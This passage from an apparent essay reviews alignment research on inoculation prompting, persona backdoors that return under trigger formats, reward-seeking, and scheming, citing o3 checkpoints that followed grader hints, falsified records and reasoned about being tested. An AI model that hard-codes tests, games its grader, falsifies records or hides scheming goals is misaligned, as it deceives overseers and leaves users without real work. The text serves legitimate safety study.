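Before training, Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt brought out the unwanted behavior, then compared this with how well the prompt inoculated against it. The correlation was 0.90 for the restaurant reviews, 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.57 both for agreeing with users and for cheating by Mixtral. A designer can therefore screen candidate prompts without a training run for each one, but a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation. The comparisons also included neutral and irrelevant prompts, so the correlations partly reflect the difference between relevant and irrelevant prompts.

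Their explanation is that a prompt that already elicits the fault removes the pressure to learn it. This fits the update rule for the trash robot, in which the factor 1 − π makes the steps smaller as an action becomes more probable. If a model would cheat 10% of the time under an ordinary request, the factor for a cheating example is 0.90. If a request to cheat raises the probability to 95%, the factor is 0.05, so the same example changes the model much less.

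Wichers and colleagues also offer a rough formula for the result:

fault after training = fault before + k × (fault in the data − fault elicited by the training prompt)

The first two quantities refer to behaviour under ordinary requests. The factor k measures how far a change learned under the training prompt carries over to ordinary requests. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1.

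Suppose the model initially cheats 10% of the time, every training solution cheats, and k is 1. The formula predicts 100% cheating after training with an ordinary request. The prediction falls to 70% if the training request already elicits 40% cheating, and to 15% if it elicits 95%.

In the main experiment, none of the inoculation prompts made Qwen-2-7B cheat before training. The formula therefore predicts no benefit from inoculation, but the prompts worked. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, suggest that early training may quickly teach a model to connect the fault with the request. The request could then start to elicit the fault during training, even if it had not done so before.

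Asking for one trait during training can also keep a model from learning another. When Wichers and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 mini against playfulness, it failed to learn empathy, which they wanted it to learn. Playful answers tend to be empathetic, so the request for playfulness had already elicited some of both.

### Separating two lessons in the same answer

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) independently developed the method and named it in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model learned both habits. When the training prompt said that the model always spoke Spanish, the model later answered in English, though often still in capitals. When the prompt mentioned capitals instead, the model still answered in Spanish but no longer in capitals.

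They also studied *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other ways. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" inoculated the model against general malice and greatly reduced this broader misbehaviour, but the model still wrote insecure code when the prompt was removed.

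Tan and colleagues propose that an inoculation prompt makes the training answers less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change its behavior everywhere. On this account, the prompt's meaning matters. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similar prompt that left them out did not.

### When the fault comes back

A model may have learned the fault but express it only when a prompt resembles its training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this by training GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. When a later question used that format, the model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

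An inoculation prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying reduced this to at most 1% in seven of ten runs. Restoring the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100% in the nine runs where inoculation had worked. An instruction to be funny when roleplaying had no effect in some runs but produced the persona 90% of the time in others. Even an instruction never to adopt an unexpected character could bring the persona back. With a different inoculation prompt, the persona returned only under instructions worded very similarly to that prompt.

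In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B models trained on harmful advice. Misaligned answers averaged 1.2% with an empty system prompt and 48.1% with the prompt used in training. That prompt was an explicit request for malice, so some of the increase may be obedience. But obedience can't explain all such cases, because Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless prompts, including one about seeking the truth, brought out misalignment in inoculated models but not in the original GPT-4.1.

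Developers may find it hard to guess which prompts will revive misalignment. Kwon and colleagues compared the model's internal activations under each test prompt with its activations during inoculated training. The similarity of the activations had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how strongly the prompt revived misalignment, compared with 0.67 for the similarity of the texts. When they suppressed capital letters instead of misalignment, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text.

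Some of the apparent benefit may come from removing a prompt the model was trained with. Riché and Warncke trained models with irrelevant prompts, including a fact about Venus, and found that some of these also suppressed what the data taught. Using thousands of rephrasings of an inoculation prompt made the wanted trait carry over better, but in most of their experiments the unwanted trait came back too. They also had trouble replicating the MBPP experiment, partly because an inoculation prompt can describe everything the training answers do, which leaves the model little to learn from them.

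This does not account for the whole effect. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, strong inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and relevant prompts worked better than placebos. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time, which is hard to explain if the prompt only hides the fault.

A few clean examples can make inoculation more reliable. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) paired the 5% of examples that showed only the wanted trait with varied prompts that did not ask for the fault. They repeated these examples to fill a quarter of training and inoculated the rest. In all six experiments, the fault appeared less often under unrelated prompts than with ordinary inoculation, and on average the models kept more of the wanted trait. Mistaking faulty examples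 for clean ones weakened the protection considerably, so this version still needs some accurate supervision.

### The same solutions, different lessons

The coding experiment supports the shaping view in one respect. Both models imitated the same hard-coded solutions, but they behaved differently when later given the same ordinary requests. What a model learns therefore depends on the solutions, on what the model would already have done under the training prompt, and on how far the resulting changes carry over to other prompts.

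We can treat imitation as a reward for each training response. If the designers want general solutions, this reward is misspecified as a target, because a model that maximised it would hard-code every test. Yet it worked better as a tool for shaping the model with the changed requests. Someone who looked only at the solutions would have had no reason to expect the difference.

A defender of the category can point out that the model given the ordinary requests learned to cheat from cheating solutions, as we would expect if those solutions were faulty. The method also depends on identifying the fault, since Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that designers must know the unwanted behaviour in advance to write a prompt that asks for it. For example, someone has to notice that the solutions hard-code the test before designers can request hard-coding.

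### A mismatch that can be repaired from either side

Wichers and colleagues describe their method as changing the instructions to fit the supervision, rather than the supervision to fit the task. This suggests that we can also understand misspecification as a mismatch between the request in the prompt and the behavior that training reinforces. If a request for a working function is paired with a function that always returns 2, designers can correct the function or change the request to match it.

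The feedback sense of misspecification fits this well if the prompt counts as part of the situation. A function that always returns 2 is a bad response to a request for a prime-divisor function, but an accurate response to a request for code that passes only one test. The designers may have no use for such code, but they do want the model to follow instructions, and changing the request makes the code an example of that instead of bad programming.

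In a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, the joint announcement of the two papers, a member of the project describes matching instructions to the reinforced behaviour as the original theory of why the method works. The researcher now thinks that inoculation mainly works by making the model behave *worse* than the training data, so that training does not strengthen a general habit of looking for hacks.

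Two experiments by Wichers and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the prompt and the training data isn't always harmful. In one, the prompts asked for cheating but the training solutions were all correct, and the model's coding did not suffer. In the other, every prompt asked for cheating but only half the solutions cheated, and the trained models still coded better than the initial model.

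Their formula suggests a narrower version of the mismatch account, in which a mismatch is harmful only when the training response is worse than what the prompt already elicits. If the response is better, the term in brackets is negative and the formula predicts less of the fault. Training on honest solutions to prompts that ask for cheating should therefore reduce cheating, even though the prompts and responses don't match. This fits the comparison model in the honest-solutions experiment, which cheated less after training with the encouraging prompt left in.

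But the evidence for using mismatched requests freely is mixed. Tan and colleagues built a dataset in which half the code was insecure and marked by a special trigger. Telling the assistant that it was evil did much less to prevent the resulting misalignment than telling it that it was evil only when an unusual token appeared. Wichers and colleagues also found that requesting toxicity before harmless Reddit replies made a model worse at following instructions, though they saw no such effect in the equivalent coding experiment.

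The mismatch account applies only where a learner receives a request. The CoastRunners boat had no prompt asking it to finish the race, so its designers could not have rewritten the prompt to ask for circling the lagoon instead. Its score was mismatched with the designers' unstated intention.

### From copied answers to reinforcement learning

The main experiments used supervised fine-tuning, in which the training answers are fixed in advance, so Wichers and colleagues could change a request without changing the answers the model learned from. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the answers itself, and a request to cheat makes it cheat more. Their results don't show whether inoculation would preserve useful skills under those conditions.

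Asking a model to cheat can weaken the push towards honest solutions, even if they earn the same reward as before, because the model produces them less often and they beat the average reward by less. Suppose an answer earns 1 if it passes the test and 0 otherwise, and an ordinary prompt yields 5% cheats, 20% honest successes and 75% failures. The average reward is 0.25. The average push towards honest solutions is their probability times their advantage over that average, or 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.15. Now suppose a request to cheat yields 90% cheats, 2% honest successes and 8% failures. The average reward rises to 0.92, and the push towards honest solutions falls to 0.02 × 0.08 = 0.0016.

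One possible remedy, which Wichers and colleagues suggested for future work, is to let the model answer an ordinary request and add the inoculation prompt only when computing the update. This keeps the model from cheating merely because it was told to, but the update then uses a different prompt from the one the model answered, and that mismatch may matter. When Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against giving false trivia answers, the training prompt later brought back broader misalignment in 11.6% of responses if the model had learned from its own answers, and in 21.6% if it had learned from another model's. They used supervised fine-tuning in both cases, which only approximates reinforcement learning.

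Results closer to reinforcement learning are encouraging but mixed. For an arithmetic task, Khalifa and colleagues added a sentence to the training prompt saying that the test would pass. Two Qwen models cheated on nearly every problem when the prompt included that sentence, and hardly at all after it was removed. But *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), citing work by Wong and colleagues, says that inoculation only partly protects against cheating in reinforcement learning. It also notes that Anthropic has used inoculation prompting in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

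O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to control more tightly what the request meant to the model. Before the final stages of training, they taught a model that unsafe behaviour belonged to a context marked by an invented word. They then used that word in place of an ordinary inoculation prompt. This reduced misalignment after both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the supervised experiments, the rate of risky advice fell from 49% to 21%, but prompts resembling those used in training raised it again, even without the invented word. An ordinary inoculation prompt reduced risky advice further and preserved more of the wanted behaviour.

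## Language models that think about their grader: when reward may become a goal

A developer can use inoculation prompting without knowing whether reward is one of the model's goals. But a language model can at least think about reward, which the trash robot couldn't do when its training began. Before any reinforcement learning, the model learns from text that includes textbooks on reinforcement learning and speculation about what AI systems want. Suppose it then solves a coding problem after reasoning about what its *grader*, the process that scores its answers, will check. The update that makes the code more probable can also make that reasoning more probable.

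### What Turner withdrew and what he kept

In a later essay, Turner withdrew one of his arguments from 2022. He had argued that reward was unlikely to become an agent's main goal unless the agent began to pursue it early in training, when it would know nothing about reward. He still finds this plausible for people, who come to care about their friends long before they learn about the brain's reward system. But language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning starts, so he now accepts that training could reinforce reward-seeking thoughts until the model values reward.

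Turner gives two other reasons for considering this more likely than he did in 2022. A model may have learned from its training text that clever AIs always chase reward, and may do the same once it sees itself as a clever AI. Giving language models particular priorities has also proved easier than he expected, and reward could be one of them. He thinks a developer who wanted a model to put reward first could tell it to, or train it to.

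He nevertheless keeps all three claims of the original essay, including the forecast that reinforcement learning will not produce systems that mainly pursue reward. He argues that his claims about the meaning of "reward" and about reward functions would stand even if someone did train such a system.

Turner doesn't think that models which cheat on coding tests have refuted the forecast, though many people thought they had. He almost agreed with them, and drafted a post admitting that part of the forecast was wrong, before deciding that the phrase "reward hacking" had misled him. The phrase covers both gaming the specification, as when a model hard-codes the answers to a set of tests, and pursuing the reward signal itself, as when a model rewrites its reward function to return the largest possible number or searches for whatever input its scoring network rates highest. Turner says that what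 people have observed is almost purely specification gaming.

Turner cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude modified its own reward function in well under 1% of roughly 33,000 trials, which is evidence against a strong tendency to tamper. But a model can also pursue reward without changing the code that computes it, by choosing whichever action it expects to score best. Turner accepts that nobody has experimental data on that.

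He has also said that he would be proved wrong by a published result in which a system, given a clear choice, prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks. The preference would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, not from instructions or examples that promote reward-seeking. The system would also have to act on the reward signal itself, for instance by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

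A second forecast concerns whether stories about misbehaving AIs are responsible for the result. To refute it, researchers would also have to reproduce the result in a model that had never seen text about AI, show that it persists after such stereotypes are removed, or trace it to reinforcement learning alone.

The forecast is narrower than Turner's own definition of a reward optimizer because it concerns only models that act on the signal. The definition requires only a reliable preference for reward without the task. A model that always gave the answer a faulty grader favours could meet the definition, but it would not count against the forecast because it would not have interfered with the grader.

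Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to establish its motive. Turner lists four explanations for why a model might write that it should do something to get higher reward. It may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating the way AIs talk in its training text, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for its own sake. Only the last would conflict with what he argued in 2022.

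### One coding agent, several motives

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris (2025) explain why good scores in training can't show what motivates a model. They treat a model as a collection of *cognitive patterns*, or computations that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. A *motivation* is a pattern that favours actions predicted to bring about a certain result. They use the word only to predict behaviour, and don't claim that the network contains anything like a desire.

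Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model, a network that judges its answers. They draw a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The agent's actions affect the test results and the reward model's score, which together determine the reward. The reward leads to an update, which helps determine which patterns still have influence once people use the agent. That influence then has further effects, such as long-term power or a world with more paperclips.

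To see how well a motivation would do, we find the thing it pursues on the graph and ask whether pursuing it would also keep the motivation in place. Suppose there are ten tests, one of which expects a wrong answer. Suppose also that the reward model gives up to 5 points but deducts one if the agent admits a weakness in its code. An agent that wants only what its developers want passes nine tests, admits the weakness and earns 13. Three other agents can earn 15:

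| Agent | Why it earns 15 | What it may do in use |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker, which wants reward itself | It does whatever scores best | Perhaps act as if it were still in training |
| Schemer, which wants paperclips decades from now | High reward keeps it in place until it can do more | Try to gain power |
| Mixture of habits, such as passing every test and flattering the reward model | Each habit earns part of the reward | Depends on the habits; perhaps much the same as in training |

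The result can also depend on what the agent is able to do. An agent that wanted a high number in the training log would pass tests if that were the only way to raise the number. If it could edit the log, it might do that instead. Editing the log would not change the reward used for updates, so it would not reinforce the motivation.

Since three of the agents earn the same reward, other factors must determine which one training produces. Reward-seeking and scheming are simple because one goal covers every task. There are far more long-term goals than ways of wanting reward, which favours schemers. Habits are quick because the agent doesn't have to work out why to follow them. They have to be extended for each new kind of task, but if developers use only a few reward functions, one habit for each may be enough. A schemer that only ever acts to earn reward may even lose its original goal and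 become a reward-seeker.

Training could still produce the agent that earns 13, because it rarely finds the behaviour that earns the most reward. Many current models probably finish training without ever trying some of the cheats that would have earned reward. But the wrong test and the penalty for candour put this agent at a disadvantage. If the developers correct both, it earns 15 like the others. Inoculation prompting can also help it, by asking for the behaviour that the reward favours.

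Mallen and Shlegeris also note that an agent that wants to please its developers may lose a point for refusing to hard-code the wrong test, and conclude that they want hard-coding. It would then act like a reward-seeker until somebody convinced it otherwise, whereas a real reward-seeker would keep hard-coding even after that. The faulty reward would have given the agent a false belief about what its developers want without changing its goal.

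The graph describes a single typical episode, so it leaves out the order in which an agent learns things. An agent that was caught trying a clumsy cheat early on might never try a subtler one that would have been rewarded. The graph also leaves out reflection, through which a capable agent might revise its goals.

### Wanting reward, return or influence

In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), Mallen argues that reward is only one of several things an agent might want for similar reasons. He calls an agent a *fitness-seeker* if it wants to be selected or wants something that is a close cause of selection.

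The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward for the current episode. Another agent might care only about the *return* on its current action, which is the quantity that basic policy-gradient methods use to reinforce that action:

return at time t = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at time t and γ is again the discount. Language models usually get one reward at the end of an episode, in which case the two agents behave identically. They can differ if developers also reward individual actions. Suppose the action of writing a clear plan earns 2 points of approval but lowers the final reward by 1. An agent that cares only about the final reward skips the plan, while one that cares about its return on the action writes it.

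An *influence-seeker* wants to be the system that people end up using, whether or not this brings reward. Developers could try to distinguish it from a reward-seeker with an *honest test*. They would give the agent full control over its weights and training inside an isolated container, truthfully tell it that it has this control, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A reward-seeker should do so even if it expects the developers to reject it afterwards, while an influence-seeker should decline to keep its chance of being used.

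The test works only if the agent believes the offer. Mallen also worries that if developers use the results to keep training away the reward-seekers they notice, they may end up with influence-seekers or schemers, which are harder to notice. He doesn't expect real models to fit any of these descriptions cleanly, and even a small long-term ambition in a reward-seeker could make it more dangerous.

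### When would thoughts about reward win?

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy model to work out when reinforcement learning should favour reasoning about reward over skills that earn reward without it. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that involve such reasoning and those that do not:

expected reward = p × s + (1 − p) × l

Here p is the probability that an attempt involves reasoning about reward, s is the average reward of such attempts, and l is the average reward of the others.

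Training raises p when s is greater than l. With the simplest policy-gradient rule, the push is proportional to p × (1 − p) × (s − l), the same form as the push towards the trash robot's button. If p is 0.01, s is 0.6 and l is 0.4, this product is about 0.002. In the other 99% of attempts, the model practises the task without thinking about reward. If this practice raises l to 0.6 before p has grown much, the push disappears, and the model can keep scoring well while rarely thinking about reward.

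Now suppose the model trains on 100 such tasks, and a tenth of any increase in reasoning about reward on one task carries over to each of the others, while task-specific skills don't carry over at all. The push toward reasoning about reward on each task becomes about 11 times as strong (1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9), but task-specific skills improve no faster than before. This makes reward-seeking much more likely to take over before those skills catch up.

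More varied training therefore makes reward-seeking more likely in the toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more tasks are needed for it to prevail, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations with differing tasks gave similar results. If this holds for real models, it creates a difficulty for developers, because more varied training is also the natural remedy for an agent like the one in CoinRun.

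The result assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The toy model also assumes that both approaches can reach a perfect score, that improving at one doesn't help with the other, and that the effects of different tasks simply add up. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that several of its assumptions are unrealistic. It proposes testing them on language models in which researchers can measure or set these quantities, but reports no such experiment.

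Commenters questioned whether reward-seeking has the advantage it has in the model. One suggested that a task-specific drive might keep the agent focused on the best strategies for that task and so be easier to improve. Another noted that arithmetic also carries over between tasks without being reward-seeking. Varied training might therefore mostly produce general skills rather than reward-seeking.

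### What changed during o3's training

The best public evidence about a real training run concerns o3, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. In March 2026, OpenAI reported on checkpoints (saved copies of the model) taken during part of the reinforcement learning that improved its abilities, before any safety training.

The model reasoned about feedback and oversight more often during this period, in both ability and alignment tests. In the alignment tests, it remarked that it was being tested for alignment in 20.6% of samples, up from 2%, although it had not trained on such tests. In at least one scenario, it reasoned more about oversight while the total length of its reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. It also searched its environment for a grader more often.

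The model thought more about reward even though, as far as OpenAI could observe, successful cheating on the training tasks remained very rare throughout training. Faulty feedback is therefore not an obvious explanation for the change, and correcting the few bad rewards might not have prevented it.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a more direct test of the same model. The prompt asks for an odd or an even number but contains a hint that the other kind earns reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one or the released o3. It also followed hints labelled "score" or "grade", but not ones labelled "cost" or "loss", so it was not just responding to any conspicuous hint. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt stated that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning.

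One commenter argued that only something close to a reward-seeker would behave like this, because a schemer would not reveal itself over a toy problem. Another replied that we can't tell what the model is. They argued that its training had so far put little pressure on it to look aligned, and that a schemer had little to lose because developers were unlikely to carry out expensive retraining over one odd number. The reply seems right about this model, but it would be less convincing for a model whose developers retrained it after every such incident.

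The test also shows how hard it would be to make an honest offer that the model believes. When the prompt warned of human review, the model often reasoned that the warning was a bluff. A model that looks for a hidden purpose in every prompt may also take an honest test for a bluff.

Safety training changed the model's behaviour but left its motive unclear. In a scenario where the model could avoid penalties by falsifying records, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% at the late checkpoint to 0.7% in the released o3, and the rate of reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI had not yet determined whether the model now behaved well for good reasons or had stopped writing its reasons down. In an impossible coding task, the rate of reasoning about oversight fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

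### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't rely on a model's written reasoning. If a model is trying to satisfy its grader, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change.

They generated thousands of memos, articles and manuals about an invented world. In one version, OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the other version, the preferences are reversed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each version, gave both copies the same coding tasks and compared the results:

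gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when the grader prefers loops

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The leadership needs to have the opposite preference because, in earlier trials that gave only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing, so following the grader could have been an attempt to be helpful. The documents also never showed an AI acting on these preferences, so the models had no examples of this to imitate.

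Højmark and colleagues applied the test to four o3 checkpoints from before safety training, using three choices of coding style and 14 sets of tasks. On average, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, whether the opposing party was the leadership, users or an invented European law. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority.

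They then repeated the experiment with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. The invented documents set completing the task against honesty, with the grader rewarding one and the leadership wanting the other. The model broke its promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
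|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The 87% rate was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had seen any of the documents, so learning that the grader wanted the task completed changed little. Learning that the grader wanted honesty made the model much more honest.

This fine-tuning only trained the model to predict the documents and did not reward it for either choice. In the trash robot example, a reward of 1,000 for waiting had no effect because the robot never waited, whereas the late checkpoint changed its behaviour because of a reward it had only read about. Its past updates may still explain how it came to do this, but to predict what it will do, we also need to know what it believes about its grader.

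Training on faulty feedback seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared these with the original models on short Python tasks. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so the models appear to have learned something broader than that one loophole.

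The test can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that wants approval as a means, for example to avoid being modified. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that both kinds of model would side with the grader while it had power over them. Most of the tasks were short, and the trend over training comes from a single run. A new model might show no gap only because the documents had not changed its beliefs.

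They also cite Anthropic's finding that another model, Claude Fable 5, internally represents its grader, sometimes without writing about it. Suppressing this representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This shows that thoughts about the grader can affect what a model does, but not why they do. A model that thought about its grader to find out what its developers wanted could respond to the suppression in the same way.

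None of these results would refute Turner's forecast. In the promise experiment, the model chose between honesty and completing the task, so the experiment didn't test whether it would choose reward over completing the task. The test with odd and even numbers comes closer, because the model gave up what the user had asked for. But the model didn't interfere with the reward signal, and the test used one toy problem rather than a variety of tasks.

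### When an error in the reward becomes an error in the goal

If a model pursues reward, its reward can literally be misspecified as a target. The coding agent with the wrong test would try to pass that test, and would have a reason to look for other grading errors that nobody found during training. Its designers would need the robust grading that Turner hoped to do without, at least against errors the agent could find.

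The target sense does not directly apply to a system made up of habits, such as the CoastRunners boat. Imagining a perfect maximiser might still help designers spot errors that the boat could run into later, but it would not describe the boat's goals.

An influence-seeker or a schemer treats reward as a means to another goal. It would exploit an error in the reward function when this helped it stay in use, and leave the error alone when it might get caught. Correcting the reward function would remove some opportunities to cheat, but it wouldn't give such a model a better goal. Its developers would also have to examine the tests they use to decide which models to release.

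A reward-seeker can also be wrong about what earns reward. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behaviour after reading about an invented grader, although nobody had changed the real one. Even a correct reward function could therefore lead to bad behaviour if the model misunderstood what the function rewarded.

Turner and his critics therefore disagree partly about facts that may differ between systems. These facts may even differ within a single model, since Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking relative to a particular range of inputs. A model might do what seems to please the user in ordinary conversation, but reason about its grader when a coding task resembles its training. An error in the reward function would then be an error in the model's goal only during the coding task.
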